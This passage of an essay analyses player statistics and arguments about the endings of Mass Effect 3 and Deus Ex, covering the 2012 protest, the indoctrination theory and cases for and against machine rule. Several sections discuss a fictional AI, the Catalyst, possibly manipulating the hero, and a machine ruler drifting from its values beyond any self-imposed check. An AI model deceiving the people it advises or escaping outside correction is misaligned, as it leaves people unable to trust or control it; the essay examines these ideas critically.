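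The July and November data almost certainly don't cover exactly the same players. Gamepressure's *Mass Effect* gives the remaster's release date as 14 May 2021, so the July data cover about ten weeks and the November data could cover nearly six months. People who rush through a remaster in its first weeks are probably devoted fans who already know the preparation needed to arrange the peace. The July figures may also include players who finished the war but gave up before the ending.

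The result holds, however, even if the 91% is considerably too high. For each percentage point that the 91% drops, the minimum drops by one point. If the geth had survived for only 80% of the people in the November data, at least 25% would still have saved them and then killed them. The minimum falls to zero only if the geth survived for 55% or fewer. Even in 2013, when peace was much rarer, they survived for 73%.

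So Destroy can't be read simply as a vote against machines. Players who let one of the two peoples die slightly preferred the geth to the quarians, who made them, by 11% to 9% in 2021 and by 37% to 27% in 2013. Many who chose Destroy must have accepted the death of an ally to get rid of the Reapers, or perhaps to see Shepard survive.

### What was BioWare counting?

BioWare's post gives no sample size. The sample was probably large, since the remaster sold on several platforms, but a large sample wouldn't fix the other problems.

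It isn't clear whether the percentages refer to people or to playthroughs. AIPT's *Bioware celebrates Mass Effect's N7 Day with a sweepstakes, player stats* (2021) reports that 45% of "players" chose Destroy and that 8% of "playthroughs" ended in Refusal, though both numbers come from the same graphic. PC Gamer's *Mass Effect* article on the July data similarly complained that nobody could tell a player's first run from their fifteenth.

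As with *New Vegas*, repeat playthroughs could change the results considerably. In the Push Square forum thread *The next Mass Effect*, one player describes Synthesis as a "rational, logical" first choice but reports picking Destroy in every later playthrough. If that person has finished the game five times, they would add four Destroy endings and one Synthesis ending to a count of playthroughs, but only the Synthesis ending to a count of first choices. Other players choose the same ending every time, such as a commenter on Push Square's news story who chose Synthesis in both the original game and the remaster because "It would have felt wrong to choose anything else."

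Refusal is especially prone to double counting. It earns no achievement for finishing the game, so a player who refuses out of curiosity has a good reason to reload and choose again. BioWare may have counted that player under Refusal, the later choice or both.

Some players also had war scores too low for Synthesis, and BioWare didn't publish how many. If a fifth of players fell short, the 30% who chose Synthesis would be 37.5% of those who could have chosen it. Synthesis would still trail Destroy overall, but the gap might be much smaller among players who could choose any ending, depending on what the other fifth chose.

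Some players never reached the Catalyst. According to the Epic Games Store's *Mass Effect Legendary Edition* page, 28% of its players have the achievement for defeating a harvester, a large enemy in the third game, and 25% have the one for calling down an orbital strike. These achievements don't measure completion, but they suggest that most owners on that store never got far into *Mass Effect 3*. Those who did had spent a very long time with Shepard and probably cared more than most about whether Shepard lived.

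Many buyers of the remaster already knew the endings, too, having had nine years to read about them, argue about them and watch them online. The share of players who made peace in the geth storyline rose from 36% in 2013 to 80% in 2021, which suggests how much the players had changed. Likely reasons include their experience and the fact that the remaster contains all three games. Dygas reports that 65% of its players carried their saved games forward. In 2013, according to The Escapist, 64% of players never met Wrex in the third game, most likely because they hadn't imported a save. Choices made with full knowledge of the epilogues may well be more considered, but we can't tell from them whether people would trust the Catalyst's offer when they first heard it.

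Even a perfect count of players' choices can be misleading about what they like, because players can easily accept a character they don't much want. In the November data, 97% of players let Diana Allers, a reporter, join the ship in the third game, while only 85% recruited Garrus in the first. Dygas concludes that Allers was "more popular", yet Garrus was the most-used companion in the first game, and one Push Square commenter wished to be among the 3% who had left Allers behind.

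### Deus Ex has no count at all

Nobody knows what share of *Deus Ex* players merged with Helios. The game came out in 2000, years before developers routinely tracked players' choices, and Ion Storm had no comparable data to publish.

The nearest substitute would be *Deus Ex: Revision*, a fan-made overhaul with achievements. The achievement-tracking site Exophase follows 4,520 *Revision* players, but its overview gives no rates for the separate endings. Such rates would show little anyway, because *Revision* requires an installed copy of the original game and so attracts people who already own *Deus Ex* and want to play a new version of it. Its audience is also small, peaking at 694 simultaneous players in October 2015, according to SteamDB, which records player numbers. Of the tracked players, 77 have all 255 achievements. Collectors like these would play any ending that carried an achievement,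 regardless of what they thought of Helios.

Informal discussions are even weaker evidence. In *Choice* (St. Martyne, 2008), a thread on the game database MobyGames, seven people gave their preference. Five favoured Tracer Tong's dark age, two favoured Helios, and nobody favoured the Illuminati. The seven weren't a random sample of players, and even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for Tong's support would run from 29% to 96%. Two had played all three endings and were naming a favourite, which isn't necessarily the one they chose first. Another "actually hated" Tong's idea but sided with him because he seemed nicer than the others.

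PC Gamer asked four of its writers which Deus Ex ending they chose. John Walker chose Tong, Tony Ellis the Illuminati and Tom Francis Helios, while Tim Edwards picked a hidden joke ending in which everybody dances. Walker later wrote in Rock Paper Shotgun about replaying the game, this time merging with Helios.

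## Was the anger at Mass Effect 3 a rejection of machine rule?

It mostly wasn't. Players began protesting within days of the game's release on 6 March 2012, and they mainly wanted their earlier decisions to matter and their favourite characters to be all right. But a popular fan theory that developed during the protest contains a good reason to distrust an offer of machine rule.

### From the petition to the Extended Cut

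By late on 10 March, 12,878 people had voted in a poll on BioWare's forum. *The Mass Effect 3* (2012), a thread on the forum of another BioWare game, records that 86% chose "Endings suck, we want a brighter one", 3% thought the endings were fine, and 11% only wanted Shepard's ship, the Normandy, to come down somewhere near Shepard. By the time RPGWatch reported on the poll, 36,601 people had voted for a brighter ending and 881 for leaving it alone. Angry players were more likely to vote, so the percentages don't describe players in general.

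A campaign called Retake Mass Effect raised money for Child's Play, a charity that gives video games to children's hospitals. Its petition asked for a fuller explanation of the story, an account of what players' decisions had led to, and a heroic ending (Game Informer, *Mass Effect 3 Petition Raises $40K*, 2012). The organisers also complained that the range of outcomes was too narrow (MCV, *BioWare faces petition over Mass Effect 3 ending*). BioWare replied in a statement on 16 March that it had always intended a "bittersweet ending" (Game Informer, *BioWare to discuss Mass Effect 3 endings*, 2012).

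The charity drive had raised $80,000 from 4,116 people (AListDaily, *Mass Effect charity campaign closes, declares victory*) when it stopped, after Child's Play asked the organisers to end it. Kotaku's *Child's Play Doesn't Appreciate Being Used to "Retake Mass Effect"* explains that many donors had received refunds, and that some people thought BioWare would release a new ending once donations reached a certain total.

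Other players treated the ending as a faulty product. One, who called himself El Spiko, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, as Katherine Cross recalls in *Trash Fantasias, or Why Mass Effect 3‘s Ending Was Bad Actually* (Uncanny Magazine). In Britain, three people complained to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) because the game's website had promised "radically different ending scenarios". BioWare's owner, EA, answered that players saw the consequences of their choices throughout the last three to five hours of the game. The ASA rejected the complaint on 13 June (Grande, 2012, *UK Watchdog Rejects False Ad Claims Over EA Game Endings*). It considered the three choices "thematically quite different" and thought most consumers would expect a limited number of outcomes.

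By then BioWare had given in to the criticism. Its co-founder Ray Muzyka called the feedback "incredibly painful" in a statement that OSnews reprinted. On 5 April the studio announced the Extended Cut, which would add scenes but keep the existing options. In a forum poll that opened the same day, 84% of 2,982 voters were unsatisfied with the plan, according to International Business Times' *‘Mass Effect 3’ Ending*.

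The Extended Cut came out on 26 June. Kotaku Australia asked whether it had satisfied the fans and answered, "Yes. Also, no." The site printed ten favourable comments and ten hostile ones, which shows that fans disagreed but not which side was larger.

### Craft or politics?

A complaint is about craft if BioWare could have fixed it and still offered Destroy, Control and Synthesis. Complaints about missing epilogues, plot holes and repeated scenes are all about craft. A complaint about killing the geth or changing everybody's body without permission is different, because better writing wouldn't remove the problem.

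The campaign's demands for explanations and consequences were about craft, as were the complaints to the ASA. The demand for a heroic ending concerned the plot, but it was more about Shepard's fate than about government. In a second poll from 10 March, 61% of 2,482 voters found the endings too bitter and 36% found them badly written. Neither poll had an option about who should rule, so voters who objected to machine rule could not say so.

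Better evidence comes from the many players who thought the endings were all the same. In UT Austin's *Assuming Direct Control* (2012), a sociologist who had just finished the game called the differences between the choices inconsequential. She explained her disappointment in terms of structure, the limits society sets, and agency, the freedom people have within those limits. The earlier games had set fairly wide limits, and the ending suddenly narrowed them. A player worried mainly about machine rule would hardly have found the choices so alike, since only one of them gives an immortal AI command of an invincible fleet. But the original release showed very little of the aftermath, which made this difference easy to overlook.

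Academic work also points to agency. *Is It Too Much to Ask That We're Allowed to Win* (2017), an analysis of posts on a BioWare forum, found that players were emotionally attached to the characters and expected to see the consequences of their choices, as they had in the earlier games. Pagel (2023), in *An End, Once and for All*, a dissertation at Georgia State University, argues that players and developers were fighting over control of the game. Players help produce an interactive story by playing it, so they come to feel it is partly theirs, and they protest when they think they have lost control of it. On this account, players resented BioWare, rather than a machine ruler, for deciding things without them.

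Psychology of Games explains why the last ten minutes could spoil dozens of hours of play. In a study by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, colonoscopy patients rated their pain every minute. Their later judgement of the procedure depended on its worst moment and last few minutes, and hardly at all on its length. This explains why the anger was so strong but not what caused it, since a confusing ending could do as much damage as a politically offensive one. A reader added in the comments that a story differs from a colonoscopy because its earlier hours also lose some of their value once you know they lead nowhere.

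Some players did object on moral grounds. Another reader complained that three games had taught players to make peace between different peoples and then offered them genocide. An essay on the blog The Alexandrian makes the most complete case. The writer had cured the krogan and reconciled the geth with the quarians, and then had to choose between wiping out a species he had just saved, taking away the Reapers' free will, and changing everyone in the galaxy without their consent.

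He objects to Control on behalf of the Reapers. He doesn't consider the people who would have to live under the Reapers' new commander, and neither did BioWare writer Chris Hepler when he criticised Control for rewarding the Reapers. The essay also presents these moral problems largely as inconsistencies. It allows that Destroy would suit a player who had exterminated the geth and treated EDI like a slave.

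Two of BioWare's own dissenters also complained about lost choices, and neither mentioned who would govern the galaxy. Patrick Moran, a senior gameplay designer, told TheGamer that he got upset when he read the outline because his decisions no longer seemed to matter. His email challenging the ending got no reply. He said that a good number of the team had pushed back, but that it was run "like a Navy ship", with strict reporting lines. Jay Turner, a writer who had moved to another EA studio, had misgivings about what he heard from a friend. He was fairly happy with the ending when he first played it, but became upset on a second playthrough, when he realised that his decisions mostly changed the colour of the explosions.

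Others on the team defended the ending on the same grounds. Dorian Kieken, the development director, argued that the whole of *Mass Effect 3* was the ending, because it resolved so many stories from the earlier games. Neil Pollner, a senior writer, doubted that any ending could satisfy players after three games of branching choices.

The Extended Cut provides a rough test of this. It kept the three options and made the politics of Control much more obvious, with Reapers standing guard over London and the new ruler announcing its plans. If machine rule had been the main grievance, these scenes should have made players angrier, but some critics softened. *The New Ending (more ME3)* (2012), a post on a University of Richmond blog, called the new version an improvement, though not a fix. The blogger was pleased to learn how Shepard's companions had got back to the ship and what happened to the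 squad, and to say goodbye to the love interest.

### The indoctrination theory

Some fans thought the ending was much cleverer than it looked. They believed the Reapers were indoctrinating Shepard, influencing the hero's mind as they had the Illusive Man's, and that Shepard hallucinates most or all of what happens after running for the beam up to the Citadel. In some versions of this theory, Shepard never reaches the Citadel.

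Game Rant's *'Mass Effect 3' Endings Explained*, written about two weeks into the protest, when the main forum thread had already passed 815 pages, sets out what each choice would mean:

- Control is a trap. Shepard has just told the Illusive Man that the Reapers control him and that he can't control them. The Catalyst then persuades Shepard that Shepard can, which is the same lie.
- Synthesis lets Reaper code into every organic being, much as the Reapers had earlier used code to take over the geth.
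- Destroy breaks the Reapers' hold. It is the only choice after which Shepard may be seen waking up.

The supporters cited Shepard's repeated contact with Reapers and their technology. They also noted that nobody but Shepard seems to notice the boy who dies at the start of the game. He then appears in Shepard's nightmares, and the Catalyst later takes his form. Twinfinite's *Big Unsolved Mysteries in Video Games* adds that the nightmares match the rachni queen's description of indoctrination. The colours of the choices also seem to be the wrong way round, with Control in Paragon blue and Destroy in Renegade red, as if someone wanted to put Shepard off destroying the Reapers.

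Most of these clues have more ordinary explanations. A soldier might easily dream about a child she failed to save. Control was already the Paragon option in the early draft that Dave Wilkinson described, so the colours may have carried over from that draft. The scene of Shepard waking is a reward for a high war score. The theory also turns every plot hole into a clue, so it is very hard to prove wrong. Game Rant itself acknowledged that fans might have fitted the theory to the ending afterwards.

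BioWare was slow to reject the indoctrination theory. When somebody asked about it at PAX East in spring 2012, producer Michael Gamble said only that it showed how committed the fans were, Gameranx reported. Hepler was much clearer in 2021, saying "We weren't that smart" and "We didn't write that", as Webb quotes him in *Mass Effect 3's Indoctrination fan theory is incorrect*. Hepler liked the theory and encouraged fans to write stories based on it, but the team had never held the meetings needed to plant clues throughout the game.

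He also said that fans had created the theory entirely by themselves, though BioWare had considered a similar idea. Harmon (2012), in *The Final Hours of Mass Effect 3 Sheds Light on Controversial Ending*, reports that as late as November 2011 the developers were considering a sequence in which the player would lose control of an indoctrinated Shepard. They dropped it because they couldn't make it work with the dialogue choices. The Extended Cut also counts against the theory, because it shows Control working as the Catalyst promised, a point DSOGaming made when the new scenes came out.

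### Advice from an interested machine

Hepler's denial settles what BioWare meant, but the fans were still right to question whether Shepard had good reason to believe the Catalyst. The Catalyst has a stake in the choice, since two of the options it describes would let its fleet survive. It is also Shepard's only source of information about what each option would do, and Shepard can't test any of them or reverse the decision.

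A little arithmetic shows how much its recommendation of Synthesis is worth. Suppose Shepard thinks that Synthesis is as likely to be good as bad, and that the Catalyst is as likely to be honest as manipulative. An honest Catalyst would recommend Synthesis only if it were good, and a manipulative one would recommend it either way. That makes four equally likely cases:

| | Synthesis is good | Synthesis is bad |
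|---|---|---|
| The Catalyst is honest | Recommends it | Doesn't recommend it |
| The Catalyst is manipulative | Recommends it | Recommends it |

The Catalyst recommends Synthesis in three of the cases, and Synthesis is good in two of those three. The recommendation therefore raises the probability that Synthesis is good from 1/2 to 2/3, which is weak grounds for altering every living thing in the galaxy. If Shepard were sure that the Catalyst was manipulative, the recommendation would provide no evidence.

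The same reasoning explains why fans trusted Destroy. People are more believable when they admit something that harms them, and the Catalyst admits that Destroy would kill it. But its warning that the geth would also die could be a lie to protect the Reapers, and Shepard can't check that warning either.

The Catalyst is honest about Control, but Shepard still has no good reason to trust it when making the choice. LookingGlassMind, a fan quoted by Game Rant, noticed that players wonder why they can't argue with the Catalyst, then gradually accept its options as the only ones. The writer Mac Walters first wrote the scene as a long conversation in which Shepard could ask questions and get answers. Harmon reports that Walters and the project lead, Casey Hudson, cut it down because they didn't think players needed the details. The cut left Shepard choosing the galaxy's future after very little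 questioning.

Other machines in these games ask for the same kind of trust. Helios vouches for its own fitness to govern, and President Eden cites its programming as proof that it is infallible. A human regent who recommended his own successor would deserve suspicion too, so the objection isn't to machines as such. An offer of machine rule could overcome that suspicion if people had independent evidence, time to examine it and a way to change their minds.

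Players can share this distrust without believing the theory. A writer for Siliconera took the endings at face value and still preferred Destroy and Refusal. She liked that Refusal keeps the Reapers' "tentacles" out of the solution, and worried that the Shepard who commands the Reapers might lose touch with people or eventually restart the harvest. This is an objection to machine rule, based on whether the ruler would change as well as whether it could be trusted, but the petition was about something else.

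### The ending that fans made for themselves

Some players rewrote the ending in a fan-made modification, the Happy Ending Mod, which first appeared in 2012. PC Gamer's *Mass Effect's 'Happy Ending' mod is now available for the Legendary Edition* describes its successor for the remaster. In Audemus, Scottina123 and KoshVader's *Audemus' Happy Ending Mod (AHEM)*, the Catalyst never appears. The Crucible fires by itself and destroys only the Reapers, for reasons based on Hepler's unused idea about heavy elements. The geth and EDI live, the relays are undamaged, and Shepard's companions find Shepard alive. A player whose war score is too low still gets a disastrous ending.

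Although the protest was about lost choices, the mod removes the final choice. The Alexandrian's essay had similarly argued that one ending with no choice would have worked better, because it would have preserved the results of all the earlier decisions. Fans who liked this solution evidently cared more about the consequences of those decisions than about having several options at the end.

Audemus says that if Destroy has no real drawbacks, there is no point in keeping the conversation with the Catalyst, because "you'd have no reason not to pick destroy". This assumes that players choose Control or Synthesis only to avoid the drawbacks of Destroy. If that were generally true, very few of the 17% who chose Control would have wanted a machine ruler. But Audemus is speaking for one group of players, and some people like Synthesis for its own sake. One of the two versions of an earlier mod by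 JohnP kept the Catalyst and all three options and only added the reunion with Shepard. Someone asked Audemus for a version like that.

The new epilogue also reuses a few pictures from the Synthesis ending, including one of quarians and geth living side by side. In the mod, they live together because Shepard made peace between them, without anyone having to become a cyborg.

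## What reasons do players and critics give for and against?

Tom Francis, who merged with Helios in Deus Ex, makes the shortest argument for a machine ruler. "Only two things can go wrong with a dictator - stupidity or evil," he wrote in PC Gamer, and he thought Helios was too clever for the first and he himself was too decent for the second. He was confident that the AI's knowledge and processing power would survive the merger, but less sure that Helios was good or that it wouldn't overpower his own "glowing wonderfulness". Still, he reasoned that Helios was sentient enough to want something without knowing what, so it needed a person to work out right and wrong. He also thought he was a better choice for this than Everett or Page.

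### Stupidity or evil

The essayist nulltheorem also thinks Helios lacks values rather than having bad ones, and quotes Helios describing its own existence as "Pure. Disconnected. Alone. Stagnant." Nulltheorem is impressed that Helios waits for Denton's answer instead of forcing or punishing him. But this is weak evidence of good character, because Helios needs Denton to switch on the router before they can merge.

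Francis also assumes that the merged ruler would combine the best traits of Helios and the human. It could instead end up with Helios's values and the human's grasp of economics, which would be a disaster.

Even if the merger goes as Francis hopes, a ruler can be clever, well-meaning and still wrong. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *What's Right With Mass Effect 3's Ending*, John Walker describes the Reapers as sincere but "wrong from a position of enormous power". Walker, who was neither stupid nor evil, made a similar mistake as a player. He sided with the geth in their war with the quarians without realising that the quarians would all die as a result.

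Francis could answer that a mistake on that scale is a kind of stupidity. That would make his first claim nearly true by definition, but his second, "Helios isn't stupid", would be much harder to believe, because it would have to mean that Helios never makes a terrible mistake. Its predecessor Daedalus had already put two resistance groups on a list of terrorists.

His claim not to be evil is weak for a different reason: it describes him before the merger. Someone who could suddenly hear every conversation on Earth would learn of every murder while it was still a plan. After a year of that, he might sincerely conclude that preventing those murders matters more than privacy. Francis would then think he had simply learned something, even though such a ruler would have frightened him before the merger.

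Voters often misjudge whether a candidate is clever or honest, but they can correct the mistake at the next election. Francis has to be right about Helios and himself the first time, because nobody could remove them afterwards. His remark about Everett and Page is therefore his best argument, since he only has to be better than the other candidates. But the argument works only if somebody has to have this power, which Tracer Tong denies.

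### Walker's second choice

Walker was 22 when he first finished *Deus Ex*, and he chose Tong's dark age. He explained in PC Gamer that he thought the game was about the evils of capitalism and the gap between rich and poor, and saw destroying the network as the only way back to equality. When he replayed it fifteen years later for Rock Paper Shotgun, he was no longer sure why he had made that choice. He now thought cutting off communication would "damn billions to misery and death". He wouldn't give Everett any power either, because Everett lies to the old man in his care and torments him with false promises, so Walker merged with Helios.

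Walker called a truly benevolent dictatorship the fairest form of government, but impossible. He let it work in the game because he was playing a fantasy. His switch to machine rule in his second ending mostly reflected a change of mind about Tong, and he still didn't believe that such a ruler could exist. Someone comparing only his two endings would wrongly conclude that he had come to support machine rule.

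Walker assumes that the dictatorship works, which removes Francis's difficulties and leaves only the disagreement about whether even a perfect ruler would be acceptable. St. Martyne, who started the MobyGames thread about the endings, thinks not. He worries that a bug might drive the new ruler mad, but he would reject Helios even if everything went well. He argues that people "must be allowed to make their own mistakes" because that is how they develop. Without mistakes, he expects a stagnant, engineered society with no tensions or ambitions.

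A perfect ruler would presumably know this too, and could let people choose the wrong career or the wrong husband, stepping in only when they were about to hurt somebody else. Mistakes often harm people who didn't make them and who learn nothing useful from them, as with those killed by the Gray Death, a plague that Page's organisation made. The stagnation argument therefore works better against a meddling dictator than against a wise one. The remaining objection is that people under Helios could make their own mistakes only for as long as Helios allowed it.

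### Human, flaws included

In PC Gamer, Tony Ellis says he sided with the Illuminati because "I want human beings to control human destiny". He concedes that its members are flawed and fallible, but says this is what being human is about. He thinks only a Linux programmer could expect culture to flourish in a perfect world run by machines. He cites Orson Welles's remark that Italy had thirty years of terror under the Borgias and produced Michelangelo, while Switzerland had five centuries of democracy and peace and produced the cuckoo clock.

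Welles spoke the line in *The Third Man* as Harry Lime, a racketeer whose diluted penicillin has harmed children. Lime ranks a democracy below a family of violent princes, which makes the line an odd argument for human self-government. The Italians of the time also suffered the violence, while later visitors to the Sistine Chapel enjoy the art.

The larger problem with Ellis's position is that it doesn't specify which "human beings" should have control. Under the Illuminati, a handful of humans would control human destiny, and everyone else would have no more control than under Helios. His principle doesn't clearly exclude the merger either, since Denton starts out human.

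A better reason to prefer human rulers, which Ellis doesn't give, is that they grow old, quarrel with one another and depend on large numbers of other people to carry out their orders. Each of these weaknesses gives the people they rule a chance against them. Everett's committee would largely avoid depending on other people by using Helios, much as the Courier does by using House's robots.

### Benevolent for whom?

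In St. Martyne's thread, a player called worldwideweird put scare quotes around "benevolent", asked "for whom?" and added that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The question is difficult for Helios because the vaccine for the Gray Death is scarce in *Deus Ex*. If two cities need the vaccine and there is only enough for one, even a ruler who loves everybody equally has to leave one city without it. Good motives rule out some options, such as selling the vaccine to the highest bidder, but they don't determine which city should get it.

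Helios's supporters can fairly reply that a parliament would face the same shortage and might well send the vaccine to marginal seats. A ruler with no election to win could at least apply a consistent rule, such as saving as many people as possible. The city that went without would still have no way to challenge the rule or the figures behind it.

The same player also argues that computers can't be trusted, citing HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the reader's own PC. The PC is the better example, because screenwriters make computers murderous to excite audiences. The player's other reason is that merging with Helios "felt too self-important". Players rarely refuse the role because they are uncomfortable thinking themselves fit for it. Francis's argument contains no answer to this objection except confidence.

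### Control and the problem of time

PopMatters' *The Fallible Morality of 'Mass Effect 3'* makes a clear case for Control, which ends the war, avoids genocide, leaves the political order mostly as it was and requires only Shepard's death. Control also follows a rule that Paragon players have kept for three games, to let an enemy live even if he deserves to die. The argument is persuasive when the alternative is killing the geth.

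A player in the Straight Dope message board thread *Mass Effect 3* argues that the value of Control depends on how far the player trusts Shepard to look after the galaxy for millennia. A pure Paragon has repeatedly had the chance to do terrible things for personal gain and has always declined, so he sees some reason to expect the same of Shepard with a fleet. He would not trust a Renegade as much. His own Paragon seriously considered Control, knowing that he would make the Reapers destroy themselves at the first sign that he had overreached, but ultimately chose Synthesis.

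This is the most careful defence of Control, because it relies on a record of past decisions instead of a promise. But the record covers only a few years, and a player can reload the game after a decision turns out badly, so a spotless record may partly be the result of reloading.

Jenni Lada worries about what happens after those few years. In Siliconera's *Looking Closely At Mass Effect 3*, she calls the new ruler's speech one of the creepiest things she has ever heard. To her, it sounds as if uploading Shepard's mind has erased Shepard's sense of self, and the ruler now consults memories of a woman it used to be. Things may go well at first, but in hundreds or thousands of years the war will be a distant memory, and the ruler may dislike how people use their freedom. Lada thinks a Renegade Shepard especially might restart the harvest, because she won't let people be idiots after all that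 she and others sacrificed for them.

The new ruler wouldn't have to become cruel for this to happen. It would only have to feel let down. Even a small risk of such a change matters over a long enough reign. Suppose that the ruler has a 1% chance of going bad in any century. The chance that it is still good after *n* centuries is 0.99^*n*, which gives:

| Length of reign | Chance that the ruler is still good |
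|---|---|
| 100 years | 99% |
| 1,000 years | 90% |
| 10,000 years | 37% |
| 50,000 years, one Reaper cycle | 0.7% |

The risk could be lower in later centuries than in the first, because a mind that has ruled well for 10,000 years may have settled into good habits. But a mind can also settle into harmful ones, as the Catalyst did with the harvest.

The promise to self-destruct helps if Shepard breaks a rule and is ashamed of it. It doesn't help with drift, in which the rules themselves change, because a Shepard who had slowly come to think that people need stricter control would see no overreach to punish. The promise would be a much stronger safeguard if someone else could trigger the self-destruction.

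In *The disturbing implications of Synethesis (Spoilers)*, a thread on the games site Giant Bomb, ShadyPingu found the Control ending "fundamentally sound" but thought its consequences were too unclear. Another player, onan, cited Shepard's warning to the Illusive Man, paraphrasing it as "If you ever falter, we lose."

One version of Control avoids the problem of time. In *ME3 Ending Player Choices and the Subsequent Justifications*, a thread on The Escapist's forum, fdbluth explains that his Shepard wanted to command the Reapers "even for a minute", long enough to disable them or make them destroy one another. The Roman republic similarly appointed dictators to deal with emergencies for six months at most. The game sets no such limit on Shepard's control, and the Reapers stay on guard. fdbluth chose Control to end the Reapers' power, but anyone counting endings would class him as a supporter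 of machine rule.

### The case for Synthesis

Walker writes in Rock Paper Shotgun that he chose Synthesis in *Mass Effect 3* because of what he had seen in the earlier games. The geth had become capable of independent choice, and an AI and a human had fallen in love with his encouragement. Synthesis seemed to him the next step, which might unite organic and synthetic life after ages of repeated slaughter. His reasoning makes sense of the ending as the conclusion of a story. But his examples are also evidence that Synthesis is unnecessary, because the geth learned to choose and the couple fell in love without any change to their bodies.

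The defender on the Straight Dope board reads the evidence the opposite way and thinks the Catalyst has a point. He argues that organic beings evolved and don't know why they exist, whereas synthetics know that somebody designed them for a purpose, and he expects this difference to keep causing trouble. He dismisses the peace between geth and quarians as "a nervous cease-fire". He admits that changing everyone without their consent is a serious drawback, but notes that Destroy kills billions of synthetic beings who didn't consent either.

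That comparison is fair, and it should trouble players who reject Synthesis for violating consent but then choose Destroy. Most people would rather have circuits in their skin than die. But the comparison doesn't show that Synthesis is better than Control, which leaves everyone's body unchanged.

Critics of Synthesis often say that it makes everyone the same. ShadyPingu argues that Shepard wins allies by bringing very different peoples together, and that one earlier civilisation lost to the Reapers because it was too uniform to adapt. Input's *Mass Effect 3 works better as propaganda than RPG* goes further and calls Synthesis "morally identical" to what the Reapers were doing. That is an exaggeration, since the Reapers kill people and turn the remains into ships.

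A player called Karkarov answered the milder objection in ShadyPingu's thread. He argues that Shepard already has mechanical parts and is still Shepard, so aliens who gain them will keep their personalities and cultures. He considers Synthesis the only good ending because only one person dies and nobody loses their free will, while Control enslaves the Reapers.

Onan's reply is the best objection to Synthesis in these discussions. He argues that the real difference between organic beings and synthetics is how they think, so changing their bodies won't reconcile them. If Synthesis left people's minds alone, they might go on fighting. To guarantee peace, it would have to alter their minds and take away at least some of their free will.

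Karkarov's claim is modest enough to avoid the first half of this dilemma. He promises only an end to the conflict between organic and synthetic life that the Reapers use to justify the harvest, not universal peace. But he was judging by the original ending, in which glowing eyes and patterned skin were about the only visible changes. In the Extended Cut, a vengeful krogan leader seems to give up his revenge after Synthesis, which suggests that the change goes deeper than Karkarov thought.

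Another defence of Synthesis gives more weight to consent. In fdbluth's thread, a player called Dr. Paine says that her Shepard regretted acting without warning or explanation, but had faith that people would adapt and might in time even find a way to go back to being purely organic or synthetic. This would make Synthesis more like emergency surgery. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient when waiting would kill him, because he would probably agree, and he can refuse further treatment once he wakes up.

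Lada's objection in Siliconera applies even to this version. She observes that throughout the war, nobody says they want to merge with the Reapers; they want the Reapers gone. A doctor guessing what an unconscious patient would agree to should pay attention to what the patient said before passing out. The ending also doesn't show anyone finding a way to undo the merger.

### Should one hero decide?

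In Uncanny Magazine, Katherine Cross objects to the whole choice. She used to see the ending as flawed but misunderstood art. She changed her mind after she replayed the trilogy in 2020 and her partner called the ending "choose-your-colour genocide". She objects to the death of the geth, and to what looks like the enslavement of the Reapers under Control. She would enjoy being a cyborg herself, but she imagines billions of people with moral or spiritual objections to Synthesis. She calls the ending "the most toxic power fantasy writ large" because it lets one hero wipe out whole species or ways of life, offers no real alternative and doesn't treat the decision as horrifying.

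The game scholar Jesper Juul liked the ending for almost the same reason. In *Really liked the Mass Effect 3 Ending*, Juul (2012) wrote, "We get to be self-sacrificing heroes, determining the fate of the galaxy," which was roughly what he had hoped for.

Cross enjoys the parts of the trilogy in which Shepard stops wars and saves civilisations, and wishes the ending had stayed in that cheerful vein. Shepard settles the futures of the krogan and the geth too, but the krogan had been demanding a cure, and peace on Rannoch requires both sides to stop shooting. In those stories Shepard helps people get something they want, whereas at the end Shepard consults only the Catalyst.

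Kotaku writer Kenneth Shepard has defended the ending for years. Cross quotes an essay in which he argues that a crisis as large as the Reaper invasion has no perfect outcome, and that the series is about making a choice and living with it. In a short piece for Kotaku, *Mass Effect 3*, he wrote that the last choice has no right answer, and that players use it to declare what they are "willing to sacrifice" and to express their fears, cynicism and hopes for the galaxy. The Extended Cut annoyed him because it showed everything working out well whatever the player picks.

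Cross replies that *Mass Effect* has always been about achieving ideal outcomes, and players' behaviour supports her, since nearly all of them took the kind option whenever there was one. Kenneth Shepard is right that a choice reveals very little about the person making it if they lose nothing by it. His defence is weakest in its use of the word "sacrifice", because Commander Shepard has the right to give up his or her own life but not the lives of the geth.

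He seems to feel some of this himself. In CGMagazine's *To Andromeda and Back* (2018), he recalls choosing Destroy, which he calls "two counts of genocide", because it was calculated and certain. He had started the trilogy at 15, when he was angry and drawn to ruthless options, and saw his hero as a man who wanted to save himself and the man he loved. When he returned at 26, he kept making gentler choices without meaning to, and was no longer content with some of the old ones. He can regret his choice and still think the game should have made him choose. But like Walker's two visits to Area 51, his story shows how much an ending depends on when somebody played.

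John Perich offers a different defence in Overthinking It's *Mass Effect 3 and the Ethics of Revolutionary Choices* (2013). He compares Commander Shepard to a leader in Dan Simmons's novel *The Fall of Hyperion*, who learns that the gates linking humanity's worlds are part of a trap laid by AIs. She destroys them, and millions die so that trillions can live. In the original *Mass Effect 3*, every choice destroyed the relays, which the Reapers had used as a similar trap. Perich thinks ordinary morality offers no guidance in such a case. He asks readers to imagine that they have a button that would kill a billion people, and that they know for certain humanity will die out in a thousand years unless its population falls by a billion within the next century. He then asks whom they could turn to for guidance.

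They could ask the billion, since they would have a hundred years to do it. Commander Shepard has only minutes, and so has a better excuse for not asking. But Simmons's leader already governs those worlds and has what Perich calls irrefutable proof, while Shepard holds no such office and has only the Catalyst's word. Perich's argument also doesn't support every option the game offers. If a system is killing everyone, that is a reason to destroy it, as the Destroy ending does, but not a reason to take it over and run it for ever.

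Yussef Cole, in Unwinnable's *Artificial Immortality*, thinks the ending makes players surrender a power fantasy rather than indulge one, because Shepard has to accept oblivion and make way for a society with "new rules and new heroes". This describes many players' feelings well, since they had spent years with a character whom the game then took away. But Shepard gives up less power than Cole suggests, because Shepard chooses the new rules before leaving and, in the Control ending, doesn't leave.

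### What the arguments leave out

Each of these arguments depends on a particular idea of what a ruler needs. Sorting them by the five tests shows which worries came easily to players and critics:

| Argument | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| Francis in PC Gamer, for Helios | Competence and good motive |
| Walker in Rock Paper Shotgun, for Helios | Good motive, which he grants because the story is a fantasy |
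| Ellis in PC Gamer, for the Illuminati | None of the five; he wants the ruler to be human |
| worldwideweird in St. Martyne's thread, against Helios | Good motive |
| St. Martyne, against Helios | Consent, in Rousseau's sense of people taking part in their own government |
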